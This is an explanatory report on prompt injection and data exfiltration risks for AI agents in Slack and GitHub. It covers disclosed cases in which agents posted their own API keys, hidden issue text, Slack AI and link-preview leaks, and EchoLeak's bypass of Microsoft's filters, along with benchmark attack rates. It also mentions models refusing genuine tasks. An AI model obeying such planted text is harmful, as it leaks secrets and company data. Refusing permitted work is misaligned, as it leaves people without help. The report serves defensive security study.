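The shopper's sentence works only if three more conditions are met. The model must treat it as part of the job, the agent must have a tool and an account that can carry it out, and nothing must stop the action afterwards, such as a network rule or an engineer who reads the pull request. The shopper doesn't need an account at the company, because the agent uses its own. Most of the measurements below cover only whether the model follows the instruction, since the rest depends on how each company has set up its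 agent.

The planted text can be a false statement instead of a command. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) tests both. In its main example, an agent has to settle a dispute over a damaged item. The platform's order record authorises a refund of $899.99, but the buyer's evidence cites an invented policy that raises it to $1,074.99. An agent that believes the buyer still does its assigned job with the right tool, but pays the wrong amount.

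Zhang and colleagues, working at Amazon, therefore define an attack by the sender's authority, not the message's wording. For example, a buyer can say why they want a refund but can't decide what the refund policy is. In the benchmark's office scenarios, the agent is a company's internal assistant, and the attackers are vendors, partners and clients who share a workspace with the company. The agent should believe each of them about their own affairs, but not about the company's rules or records.

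### Who can write to the agent

Anyone who can post in a channel can put text in front of an agent that reads that channel. This includes colleagues, guests, partner companies' staff and anyone who has taken over a colleague's account. Well-meaning colleagues also paste in text from elsewhere, such as a forwarded email or an error log, often without reading it closely.

Integrations bring in text from people who have no access to the workspace. A support tool relays customer tickets, a bug tracker relays reports from the public, and a monitoring alert may quote what a visitor typed before the page crashed. These messages appear under the integration's name, even though an outsider wrote the text they relay.

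Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, found a real case of this. A small game bot on the chat service Discord turns users' feature requests into GitHub issues (a software project's bug reports and requests), and the bot's owner has a coding agent build the requested features. One request for a new command included a hidden addition that would have secretly awarded the requester a million points. The requester could get this text to the coding agent just by asking the bot for a feature.

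A company can control who joins a channel, but text written by outsiders can still appear in it. An agent therefore can't safely treat a channel as a trusted source, even a private one that only employees can join.

Some products check who is asking. Pluto Security found that Claude Tag starts work only on messages a person typed, and ignores requests that other software posts through Slack's programming interface. A relayed ticket therefore can't start a session on its own, but the engineer in the example above would still bring the shopper's text into the session by tagging the agent underneath it.

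### The 2026 disclosures on GitHub

The best-documented injections come from GitHub. Anyone with an account can file an issue on a public project, and projects increasingly have agents read new issues. The agents often run in GitHub Actions, a service that responds to events in a repository, such as a new issue or pull request, by starting automated jobs that may have access to secret keys.

In April 2026, security engineer Aonan Guan, working with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, disclosed an attack on three such agents. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and the GitHub Copilot Agent.

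An instruction in the title of a pull request was enough to make Anthropic's agent post its own API key as a comment, according to OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*. An API key lets whoever holds it use a service on the owner's account. Google's agent published its key in a public issue. Both agents leaked their keys through their ordinary replies, so the attacker didn't need a server to receive them. Slack's link previews can also leak secrets, because Slack itself fetches any web address that someone posts.

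In addition to relying on the model's judgment, GitHub removed sensitive settings from the agent's environment, scanned its output for secrets and put it behind a network firewall. Guan says he got past all three protections, in an account that ThreatCluster reposted.

The vendors paid Guan but told their users little. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that Anthropic paid $100, GitHub, which Microsoft owns, paid $500, and Google paid an undisclosed amount. Guan says Google paid $1,337. None of the companies published a security advisory or assigned a CVE, the public identifier that organisations use to track known flaws. A team still running an older version would have had no notice that it needed to update.

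GitHub Actions limits the exposure by default. With the standard trigger, it withholds secrets from jobs that start on a pull request from a fork, the separate copy of a project that an outsider usually works in. This helps public projects more than companies, because colleagues often work on branches of the same repository, and the default doesn't cover those branches.

In August, Elad Meged of the security firm Novee presented further flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at the Black Hat conference. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reports that an attacker could exploit them through a single untrusted GitHub issue. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that Meged stole secrets from the vendors' own repositories while the agents ran in their default configurations. Ordinary engineering teams that used the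 agents as shipped were probably exposed too.

Limiting who can start the agent gives only partial protection. *GitInject* (2026), a set of attacks on live automated pipelines, includes an issue that looks like a routine diagnostic request and asks the coding agent Cline to list private repositories in its reply. The recommended countermeasure is to let only the project's members and owners invoke Cline. Outsiders could still open issues but could no longer start the agent themselves. This fix has the same gap as Claude Tag's rule about messages from software, because a member who asks the agent to look at an outsider's issue still gives it the outsider's text.

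### Attacks by people who weren't demonstrating

Guan and Meged showed what could happen. Nakibly and Babo searched 142.7 million public issues, pull requests and comments, most of them from June to September 2026, to find out whether anyone plants such text on live projects. Both work at Radware, a security company, and Nakibly also works at the Technion in Israel. They looked for text that GitHub doesn't display to human readers but that agents receive in full.

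They found 43 attacks, or about one in 3.3 million items. Nineteen tried to steal the agent's secrets, and 16 tried to use the agent for an unrelated task. The other eight tried to falsify its verdict, for example by getting an agent that screens new issues to approve one.

The attacks were rare but showed signs of targeting. In 24 cases the text addressed a particular agent that the project ran, and nine attackers used the names of that agent's tools or output fields, which they could have learned only by reading the project's configuration. Nineteen attacks hit repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic.

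Some of the 43 were probably security research. Six sent data to services that researchers often use to prove an attack worked, and several of the targeted projects offer bounties. Another 11 came from a single account that filed the same bait issue in its own repositories, asking any agent that worked on it to star and follow the account's projects. Nakibly and Babo count all of these as attacks, which is fair from the victim's side because a stranger who collects a real key might do anything with it. However, fewer than 43 are clear cases of crime.

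The census also records only what people planted, so it doesn't show whether it worked. It excludes text in plain view, private repositories and workplace chat. Attackers may be leaving company channels alone, or they may be active there where outsiders can't count them.

Planted text can also stay up for a long time. When Nakibly and Babo checked again on 10 November, 34 of the 43 attacks were still there, some in issues the maintainers had closed. Closing an issue doesn't delete its text, so an agent that searches old issues for similar bugs could still read it.

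The study also gives reason to be cautious about detection counts from security products. Nakibly and Babo had language models sort the hidden text, then reviewed the results by hand. After they removed text that came from project templates, 1,019 items labeled as attacks remained, but their review confirmed only 32. In an earlier trial with a list of suspicious phrases, 116 of the 123 matches were false alarms, many of them from people discussing or testing prompt injection. A company that announces thousands of blocked injections may be counting its customers' security discussions, and the number means little unless somebody has read a sample.

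Much of what confused the models was harmless text meant for an agent. Two thirds of the 2,281 confirmed findings were projects coordinating their own agents, for instance with a hidden note telling other agents that an issue was already taken by one of them. Anyone who can comment could write a similar note. In ten projects, Nakibly and Babo found 47 notes recording details such as an approval or a skipped check, which would be the obvious ones to forge. They found no forged ones and did not test whether the agents check who wrote a note.

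### How often do models obey?

Nakibly and Babo also replayed the 43 attacks against five recent models, using fake tools so the attacks could do no harm. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, carried out eight of the attacks in full or in part. The other four, a larger GPT-5.6 model and three Claude 5.5 models from Anthropic, carried out none. When the researchers removed the hidden text, Luna no longer did anything the attackers wanted.

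This is encouraging for companies that use large models, but small, fast models are the natural choice for an agent that has to look at every new issue. Luna followed the injected instructions in four of the eight attempts to forge a verdict, but in only four of the 19 attempts to steal a secret.

The models sometimes resisted an attack by not doing the task. Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer for 22 of the 43 items and Claude Sonnet 5.5 for 16, although some of these refusals persisted after the hidden text was removed. An attacker who can't steer an agent may still be able to stop it from working on a genuine bug report.

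Attacks tend to succeed more often when the agent's task already involves posting or sending something. AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, includes simulated tasks in Slack, banking and a general office workspace. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) used it to test a small model with no added defences. Attacks succeeded in 58% of the Slack cases, 19% of the banking cases and none of the workspace cases.

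The difference seems to come from the tasks. The workspace tasks mostly required the agent to look something up, and it read the planted text, ignored it and answered the question. The Slack tasks required it to post messages, so it could take the attacker's action alongside one it was already taking. The workspace result may also partly reflect a weak model, which could achieve only three of the six attack goals even when asked directly. The 58% comes from one small model and is weak evidence about current large ones, but the pattern suggests a risk for agents in channels, which routinely post messages.

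How the text is labelled can matter more than which model reads it. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) ran an OpenClaw agent on a real machine with live test accounts for email and for Slack, WhatsApp and Telegram group chats. In the chats, an unverified participant mentioned the agent and asked for something harmful, such as forwarding a summary of private emails. All 15 requests succeeded with each of the five models tested.

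The same harmful goals succeeded much less often when they arrived by email, at rates between 2% and 20% depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with 2% of the emails and every chat message. Zhao and colleagues traced the gap to OpenClaw's harness, which gave group messages the same role label as the user's own instructions, so they appeared to come from the agent's owner. The harness labeled emails as tool results.

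This failure was simpler than obeying a hidden sentence in a ticket, because the stranger asked openly and the agent had no reason to think it should refuse. It's also the failure most specific to shared channels. The 100% result from Zhao and colleagues shows that a resistant model can't make up for a harness that mixes up who is speaking, but they tried only five goals in each chat app, so we can't infer how other products would do.

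Where the harness isn't at fault, the choice of model matters a lot. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) tested agents on a set of tasks involving legal filings and privileged emails. Planted text succeeded against GPT-5.2 about two thirds of the time in each of two harnesses. Against Claude Opus 4.6, it succeeded 9.5% of the time in one harness and 12.5% in another. But a low rate isn't always a sign of good judgment. One open-weight model scored better than the GPT models partly because it failed to take in the planted text at all.

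False statements like the one in the refund example are harder to catch than commands. Zhang and colleagues tested five models on 90 cases, varying the topic of the planted text while keeping the harmful result the same. They repeated the test with a filter that tries to remove manipulative content before the model reads it. The table gives the average success rates of the attacks.

| What the planted text is about | No defence | With the filter |
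|---|---|---|
| The outcome the agent should pursue | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| The rule for deciding | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| What will happen after an action | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| Which actions are possible | 19.0% | 3.9% |
| What a value in a record means | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| What is currently true | 18.6% | 12.1% |

The filter removed most instructions to the agent but was much less effective against false statements, presumably because they look like the ordinary content of a ticket or an email. Restricting which tools the agent could use hardly helped. Under one such policy, attacks succeeded 15.4% of the time, compared with 17.0% with no defence, because paying a wrong refund requires the same tool as paying a correct one.

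These rates apply when the agent's task already depends on the decision the attacker wants to change, which a real attacker can't count on. The models tested were also older, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. A newer model may accept fewer false claims, but it would still have to avoid treating a client's message about the company's own policy as evidence of that policy.

### An attacker who keeps trying

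Most of these tests use fixed attacks, in which the researchers write the planted text once and don't revise it if it fails. A real attacker can change the wording and try again, so a low attack success rate on a fixed set may only mean that the set is out of date.

Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran a three-week public competition in which people tried to redirect AI agents by planting instructions in the material the agents read, a technique called indirect prompt injection. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, in 41 scenarios that included coding agents. An attempt succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, did not reveal it in its final answer. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates per attempt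 ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The 0.5% success rate is for one attempt, and an attacker can make many. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, someone who made 200 would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. At 8.5% per attempt, 20 attempts would give about an 83% chance. Real attempts aren't independent, since people learn from their failures and some scenarios are harder than others. Still, successes against every model accumulated at a roughly steady rate throughout the competition, so participants weren't running out of ideas that worked.

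The competition was easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants could see the whole conversation leading up to their text, knew which action they had to cause and saw how the agent responded. A shopper filling in a support form has none of this information. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn, not an estimate of how often attacks happen.

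A patient outsider can partly overcome that disadvantage. Many workplace agents are commercial products, so an attacker could buy the same one, practise in a private workspace and send the target only the text that worked best. Strategies also carried over between models in the competition, and some worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios. Repeated failures, however, leave evidence. In the GitHub replay, Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged the injection in 24 of its 43 runs, and a team that reads such warnings would have a chance to block the sender.

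Model developers now use automated attackers to replace some of this human effort. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Gray Swan tested a new model with Shade, an agent trained on a range of attack strategies, including some from Gray Swan's competitions. Shade wrote injections for 85 recorded sessions of coding and personal agents, at points an outsider could plausibly reach. Because Shade trained against Claude models, the report urges caution in comparing Shade's results across models. Attacks tuned to Claude may be weaker against another company's model, which would then look safer than it is.

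Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, describe steady improvement. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an external prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan. The card for the later Mythos 5.1 describes that model as Anthropic's most robust to date on that benchmark. There is little reason to doubt the trend, which agrees with how the Claude 5.5 models did in the GitHub replay. But a better ranking means only that an attacker needs more tries, and if a channel relays customer tickets, a stranger can try as often as the support form allows.

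### Pluto Security's tests of Claude Tag

Few outside tests cover a commercial agent in a working Slack channel. In its July 2026 tests of Claude Tag, which then ran on Claude Opus 4.8, Pluto Security tried to redirect the agent as well as to plant facts in its memory. The testers used harmless instructions and delivered them by five routes:

- Slack messages, including support tickets pasted into a channel
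- the text of GitHub issues
- documentation stored in a repository
- a bug-reporting procedure that asked for private details about the agent's environment
- a repository's CLAUDE.md file, which Claude loads automatically as project settings

In most of the tests, someone then made an innocent request, such as asking Claude to summarise the issue. Claude refused every planted instruction to act for the attacker, and usually pointed out the attempt. One ticket contained an instruction to set up a daily scheduled job. Claude summarised the bug, declined to create the job and said that a person who wanted one should ask for it directly.

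In another attack, the testers changed a channel's settings to include an instruction to treat any directions in pasted tickets as already approved. They then gave Claude a ticket containing directions. Claude followed the harmless part of the setting and refused the rest.

Two of the routes had mixed results. The bug-reporting procedure included a template that asked for diagnostic information a stranger shouldn't have, though nothing in it was obviously an attack. Claude filed the report as a GitHub issue but left out the private details and warned that the template looked like an attempt to extract them. With the CLAUDE.md file, Claude followed a cosmetic rule about how to begin its summaries but refused rules that called for actions, such as posting to another channel. Text in a repository can therefore change how the agent behaves, and in this case Claude's judgment about each rule kept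 the change harmless.

Part of this resistance comes from the software around the model. When Claude reads a channel's history, the tool that fetches the messages puts a notice before them that the content is untrusted and that Claude should treat it as data. OpenClaw did the reverse in the LivePI tests by presenting a stranger's message as the user's. But no such label can guarantee that the model won't obey instructions in the messages.

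Pluto Security doesn't claim that these results prove Claude Tag is safe. It describes its set of planted instructions as small and notes that a model's judgment can vary between runs. A short run of refusals also can't rule out an attack that succeeds fairly often. An attack that works one time in ten would still fail 30 times in a row about 4% of the time, and one that works one time in 200 would do so about 86% of the time.

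Pluto Security sells security software, so it has a commercial reason to stress the remaining danger. But its caution is consistent with the competition results, in which every model was compromised by at least one participant. Pluto Security advises companies to assume that a well-made injection will eventually succeed, and to limit in advance what the agent could do when it does.

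## How can company data leave through a channel?

To steal data with a planted instruction, an attacker also needs a way to receive the data. An agent in a channel can send data out in a web address, through the tools it uses for its ordinary work, or by posting an answer where people who shouldn't see the data can read it. Data can leak through the agent's tools and answers even without an attacker.

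### Links that someone has to click

In August 2024, the security company PromptArmor reported a flaw in Slack AI, a feature that answers questions using a workspace's messages. Its report, *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, describes how an attacker with only an ordinary account in the same workspace could steal a secret from a private channel they couldn't open.

The attack depended on how Slack AI gathered material for an answer. It searched the private channels the user belonged to and every public channel in the workspace, including ones the user had never joined. It then put matching messages from all of them into the same context.

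PromptArmor's testers put an API key in a private channel whose only member was the key's owner. Playing the attacker, they then created a public channel with nobody else in it and posted an instruction worded so that a search for the key would find it. When the owner asked Slack AI for the key, the search returned both messages. Slack AI followed the instruction and showed an error message with a link for logging in again. The link led to the attacker's server, and Slack AI had added the key to the link's address. If the owner clicked, the browser would send the key to that server, where the attacker could read it in the log.

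Slack AI's flaw was to put a secret in the same context as text any member could write, then display a link the model had built from the two. The attack broke none of Slack's access rules, since the secret's owner was allowed to read both the private message containing it and the attacker's message, and the attacker never saw the private one.

The owner had little chance of noticing, because the answer cited only the private channel and the attacker's message wasn't on the first page of search results. In another demonstration, a user asked for a summary of one person's messages and got a phishing link instead. Slack AI cited the attacker's channel in that case but not in the first, so users could not rely on citations to warn them of an attack.

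On 14 August, the day PromptArmor reported the flaw, Slack AI also began to draw on uploaded files. PromptArmor thought it highly likely that hidden text in a PDF could have the same effect, which would allow attackers without a Slack account to carry out the attack. It had done its testing before the change and did not test the PDF method.

Slack initially rejected the report. On 19 August it called the evidence insufficient and explained that any member can search and read public channels. That was true but irrelevant, since the stolen key was in a private channel. In *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) took the reply to show that Slack did not yet understand the problem. PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August, and Slack deployed a patch the same day. In a statement the next day, Slack (2024) said the flaw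 applied only "under very limited and specific circumstances" and that it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

Slack has since described a wider set of protections for its AI features, including a filter on web addresses to prevent phishing, checks on the format of answers, and measures that reduce the risk of prompt injection. A separate content filter, on by default, is meant to block prompt attacks. Administrators can switch it off, but the other protections stay on. Slack does not explain how the address filter recognises a bad link or how often it misses one.

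Slack also promises that its AI features use only data the person asking can access. This rule is useful, but it wouldn't have stopped the 2024 attack, because the key's owner had access to everything Slack AI used.

These protections cover Slack's own AI features. A company that adds another vendor's agent, or builds one, has to find out how that agent handles links. A bad link may also be riskier in a shared channel. Slack AI showed its answer to one person, but everyone in a channel can see an agent's reply, and the attack needs only one of them to click the link.

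### Link previews

Messaging apps often request a linked page before anyone clicks the link. When someone posts a link in Slack, Slack's servers fetch the page to show its title or an image, which Slack calls unfurling. The server hosting the page receives the same kind of request as it would from a click. If an agent has put a secret in the link's address, that server receives the secret as soon as the agent posts the link, and deleting the message afterwards doesn't undo the leak.

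Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who publishes as Embrace The Red, warned in 2024 that link previews can leak data from a chat. *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* shows a message with a link that he posted through Slack's API, and a web server log recording the visit that Slack's preview software then made. A planted instruction could make an agent post such a link with part of the earlier conversation in its address.

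An app can fix this by switching off previews for each message it posts, using one setting for web pages and another for images, video and audio. Slack's *Unfurling links in messages* tells developers to set both, because neither affects the other type of content. Slack now advises developers to consider turning previews off for messages from a language model, but it leaves them on by default, so the protection depends on each agent's developer knowing about the problem.

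Administrators can block link previews from particular websites, according to Slack's *Manage link previews*. This helps against a site they already know about, but an attacker can use a new one.

Anthropic published its earlier Slack connector, an MCP server that let an agent read and post in Slack, as a reference implementation and left link previews on. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* (2025) shows that letting the agent post without approval of each message was unsafe, even if it could post only in a single private channel. Rehberger asked Claude Desktop to summarise a document and post the summary to a private channel. An instruction in the document made the agent post a link containing the latest message from a different channel. Slack fetched the link for its preview, which sent the message to an outside server.

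Rehberger reported the flaw on 27 May 2025. Anthropic archived the connector two days later without patching it, though Rehberger couldn't tell whether the report prompted this. The package was still getting more than 14,000 downloads a week. Anyone running a copy could fix the flaw by adding the two preview settings.

The flaw let data go elsewhere even when the agent could post only in certain channels. NIST's *CVE-2025-34072 Detail* is the flaw's entry in the US government's vulnerability database. VulnCheck's *Anthropic Slack MCP Server Data Exfiltration via Link Unfurling* rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10 and lists all default deployments as affected. Rehberger rated it 7.5.

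By February 2026, PromptArmor was finding the same weakness in several messaging apps. For *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps*, it set up a website that logged preview requests and invited people to test their own agents there and report which agent and app they had used. OpenClaw on Telegram was exposed in its default configuration. Apostol's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* also lists Microsoft Teams with Copilot Studio (Microsoft's tool for building agents) and Slack with certain bots.

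These results show that the problem exists in a range of products, but not how common it is, because the participants chose to take part and described their own setups. A logged preview also doesn't show that planted text could have made that agent write a harmful link. PromptArmor sells monitoring of AI risks in other companies' products, so it has an interest in finding such problems, but Slack's documentation confirms how previews work.

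OpenClaw users can turn Telegram previews off with one line in a configuration file. PromptArmor would also like messaging apps to offer a preview setting for each channel, so a company could make a channel safer without relying on every agent's developer. Neither measure removes the link, and a colleague could still click it.

### Images that load by themselves

An app that displays an agent's answer can also leak data by loading an image included in the answer. The best-known case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an employee's emails and files. Aim Security's research group, Aim Labs, found the flaw in January 2025, and the paper *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack.

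The attacker only had to email the employee. If the employee later asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved that email, instructions in the email could make Copilot add an image to its answer, with private data in the image's address. The employee's app immediately tried to load the image. Security researchers call this a zero-click attack, although the employee had to use Copilot.

Microsoft had protections against each stage, and Aim Labs got around all of them. A classifier looked for planted instructions, but the email read like an ordinary business request. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but missed one way of formatting them. The app would load images only from approved hosts, but one of those hosts was a Microsoft Teams service that fetched other web addresses on request. The app contacted that service, which passed the data to the attacker's server.

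Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before Aim Labs made it public, and customers didn't have to do anything. Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had used it in a real attack.

Similar flaws have kept appearing. On 5 December 2026, Fadilpašić (2026) reported three more zero-click methods, together named ReLeak, in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* reports a zero-click attack on Atlassian's assistant, Rovo, that sent Jira tickets and Confluence documents to an outside server despite an organisation-wide control on web search. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* that Atlassian fixed a flaw in August 2026 in which one crafted link made Rovo send out company data.

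A customer can do little about a flaw inside a vendor's app except limit what the assistant can read. The vendor can block outside images in the app's AI answers, or allow them only from hosts that can't forward a request elsewhere. Checking whether a host forwards requests is harder than checking who owns it, as the case of Microsoft's own Teams service showed.

### Connected tools

An agent can also leak data while doing its job, even if nobody has planted an instruction. Suppose the agent working on the failing checkout test traces the fault to an open-source payment library. It files a public bug report with the library's maintainers and includes the error log, as a careful engineer might. The log contains a customer's name and address, which anyone can now read.

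Attackers can also extract data through the tools an agent uses for its normal work. In the GitHub cases that Aonan Guan disclosed, the agents leaked their keys in a comment and a public issue, which are normal places for a coding agent to write. Pluto Security calls Claude Tag's connected tools "a second outbound path" because its writes to GitHub and other MCP tools go through the tool's connection instead of the web proxy. In Pluto Security's test with a suspicious bug-report template, Claude kept the private details out of the issue, but this depended on the model's behavior because the connection itself allowed the write.

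If the company wants the agent to fix bugs on GitHub, it can't block the site, but it can narrow the agent's access. If the agent can write only to the company's private repositories, a person has to file the public bug report in the example. For many other tools, an administrator can make Claude Tag's keys read-only, so that an agent that only needs to look up tickets can't create them.

An agent restricted to internal tools can still expose data by copying it within the company. If it copies a line from the payment log into a ticket, the log's access rules don't protect the copy, and the ticket may have many more readers than the log, including contractors.

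### The channel itself

An agent can leak data by answering correctly, as when the agent in the failing-test example quotes the payment log to colleagues who aren't allowed to see it.

Slack's documentation describes the same problem with link previews, which don't need a language model. When someone posts a link to a restricted document, an app can show a preview of it in the channel. The app can require that person to log in first, but Slack warns developers that the login is needed only to create the preview and "still broadcasts those unfurls [previews] to a conversation", where the whole channel can see them.

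An agent that checks only the permissions of the person asking can also leak data when it replies to a group. Kemple's *Data & security best practices for agentic Slack apps* describes a Slack search service that lets an agent find only what the user running the search is allowed to see. The agent's reply can still expose that information to other people in the channel who don't have the same access.

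Claude Tag has a stricter rule for private Slack channels. When Pluto Security asked Claude from another channel to summarise a private channel that the requester hadn't joined, Claude reported that it couldn't find the channel. It also refused when a member of the private channel asked from elsewhere. It read the channel normally when someone asked inside it, so the contents stayed with people who could already see them.

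That protection applies to Slack messages, not to data from a connected system such as a data warehouse. To protect that data, the company has to choose channels where every member is allowed to see it, or have the agent reply in private. Slack's own AI search replies in private, and Slack says the answers disappear when the user navigates away. By contrast, an agent's post in a channel remains visible to people who join later.

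Passwords and keys can spread in a similar way. In October 2026, Mimecast, which sells security software for email and workplace chat, said that approved AI agents were increasingly exposing companies by copying credentials between departments. In *Sanctioned AI agents, not hackers, leaking credentials between departments* (Gibson, 2026), Mimecast vice-president Heino Gevers explains how this happens. An employee in a hurry pastes a key into a shared workspace. Another department's assistant, which has permission to read that workspace, indexes the message and so copies the key into a second team's records.

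The sequence is plausible, and LiteLLM has described its own agent posting keys in Slack. In a Mimecast survey, more than 70% of security and IT decision-makers expected attacks on platforms such as Slack and Teams to harm their business in 2026. Mimecast also found that 38% of South African organisations relied only on the security built into those platforms. Neither figure counts credentials that an agent copied, so they don't show that the sequence is common or becoming more common.

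Apostol cites slightly more relevant evidence from another vendor, Nudge Security, which found that secrets and credentials made up 47.9% of the sensitive-data events it detected. This suggests that credentials often turn up where they shouldn't, but not that agents moved them between departments.

Deleting a message that contains an access key isn't enough, because other tools may have their own copies. The owner should cancel the key and issue a new one, which makes every copy of the old key useless. A leaked salary or customer address can't be cancelled in this way.

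### Egress rules

Egress rules control which outside hosts an agent's sandbox may contact. They are the main defence against an agent that tries to send data directly to an attacker's server, and they work even if the model has followed a planted instruction.

In Claude Tag, Agent Proxy enforces these rules, and by default the sandbox can't contact any host that an administrator hasn't allowed. Anthropic describes three possible outcomes for a request:

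- **Credential attached.** The request matches a rule for a connected system, such as the company's monitoring service. The proxy adds the service account's key and sends the request on.
- **Allowed without a credential.** The host is on the list of allowed websites but has no key attached, as might be the case for a public documentation site. The proxy sends the request as it is.
- **Blocked.** The request matches no rule, so the proxy refuses it and nothing reaches the host.

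Pluto Security tested the last outcome by asking Claude to contact a server that the testers owned but no rule allowed. The proxy refused the connection, and Anthropic's network log recorded one matching denial. The testers then asked Claude to summarise a normal-looking page on an unlisted host. Claude tried, and the proxy blocked that request too. A unique marker on the page never appeared in Claude's answer, which is good evidence that Claude hadn't reached the page some other way.

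The second request, for the innocent page, is the more useful test of the network rule. Claude did not refuse it, so only the rule could block it. Claude did refuse Pluto Security's disguised instruction to send data out, so that refusal, rather than the network rule, may have prevented the leak.

An agent can sometimes reach more hosts than an administrator thinks. According to Pluto Security, a request can pass if any one of three settings allows its host: the list for the connection, a general list of domains, or a broader setting for the agent's environment. A team could therefore list only five hosts for its channel while the broader setting allows far more.

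Web search is also an exception because it runs on a server that these rules don't cover. Pluto Security's test with the unlisted page showed that Claude couldn't use web search to open a page chosen by an attacker. Pluto Security didn't test whether private data could leave in a search query. An attacker would need a way to see the query, so this route is less convenient than a link.

### What egress rules leave open

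An egress rule like this controls only requests that pass through the sandbox's proxy, and in most of the cases above, the data leaves by another route.

| Route | What sends or shows the data | Do the sandbox's egress rules stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request to an outside server | The sandbox | Yes, unless a rule allows the host |
| Clickable link | The reader's browser | No |
| Link preview | The messaging app's servers | No |
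| Image in an answer | The app displaying the answer, sometimes through another service | No |
| Issue, pull request or other write | The connected tool | No, if the agent has permission to write there |
| Answer posted to the wrong people | The channel | No |

Link previews are the easiest of these to overlook. If an agent can post a link to an attacker's server in Slack with previews on, Slack will contact that server, even if an administrator has blocked the agent from reaching unlisted hosts. Pluto Security filtered out visits from Slack's preview software in its own tests so that it didn't mistake them for visits from Claude. Pluto Security does not report whether Claude Tag turns previews off for its own posts, so a company using it should check.

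Approved websites also need review, because data can leave through them. The proxy can confirm that a request is going to an approved website, but that website may accept uploads from anyone or, like the Teams service in EchoLeak, forward requests to another address. If an administrator allows a public file-sharing site so that the agent can download one file, the agent may also be able to upload files there.

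## Whose permissions should an agent in a shared channel use?

Egress rules limit where an agent can send data, but the account it uses determines what data it can get. In a shared channel, the agent could use the account of the person who asked or its own. A company could also require both the person and the agent to have permission.

To compare these options, suppose a company has a private Slack channel with 40 members, all employees. Only 12 people in the company may read the repository containing its payment code, and all 12 are in the channel. The channel has an agent that can connect to GitHub, and each option lets a different number of the 40 members use it to read that code.

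### Acting as the person who asked

According to Tenable's *Understanding Claude Tag’s access model in Slack* (2026), Slack's GitHub integration uses each person's own GitHub credential, so someone who types a GitHub command in a channel gets only what they could already see. Slack's Jira and Asana apps work the same way.

OpenAI's in-house data agent uses the asker's own token to access the data warehouse, which Xu and colleagues describe as "strictly pass-through" access. If the asker isn't allowed to open a table, the agent tells them or looks for another table they can use. This protects the restricted table, but two colleagues who ask the same question in the same channel could get figures from different sources.

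In the example, 12 people could use the agent to read the repository. If any of the other 28 asked, GitHub would reject the request, even if they had persuaded the model to try. The agent never has more access than the person asking, which removes the simplest form of the confused deputy problem. The company also has only one list of permissions to maintain, because anyone who loses access to the repository also loses access through the agent.

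The 28 could still read the agent's answers to the other 12.

Acting as the user is also harder when several people give the agent instructions in one thread. Suppose one of the 12 asks the agent to find a bug, and one of the 28 replies, "Can you paste the settings file too?" If the agent keeps using the first person's account, the colleague is using that person's access, which is the confused deputy problem again. If it switches to the colleague's account, it loses access to the repository halfway through the job.

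Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) illustrates this objection with the example of a channel where three engineers and a product manager are debugging together. It argues that no one person would be the right choice every time. Slack's GitHub integration avoids the problem because each command comes from one person and stands alone. In a conversation with an agent, a reply such as "yes, and include the settings" can change a task that someone else started.

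Another objection is that nobody is making a request when an agent runs on a schedule, for example to check for failing tests at six every morning. The agent could use the account of whoever set up the schedule, and OpenAI allows something similar. Its *Using Slack in ChatGPT* describes tasks that start when a message appears in a channel and depend on one user's Slack connection. Sharing such a task doesn't share the connection, so a colleague who wants a copy has to connect their own account and have access to the same channels.

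Unattended work can therefore run under a person's account, but each task then depends on that person. If they change teams and lose access to the channel, a task their old team relied on may stop working.

A planted instruction can also do more harm when the agent uses a personal account, because most people can open far more than any one task needs, including their own email and private documents. Anthropic's post says it wants to keep those accounts out of the channel so that the channel can "never become a side door into someone's private documents".

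### Giving the agent its own identity

Under agent identity, Claude Tag opens pull requests as the Claude GitHub App and queries the data warehouse through a service account. An administrator puts the keys, repositories and other settings Claude Tag needs into an access bundle, then attaches the bundle to a channel, a workspace or every Slack workspace the company has connected.

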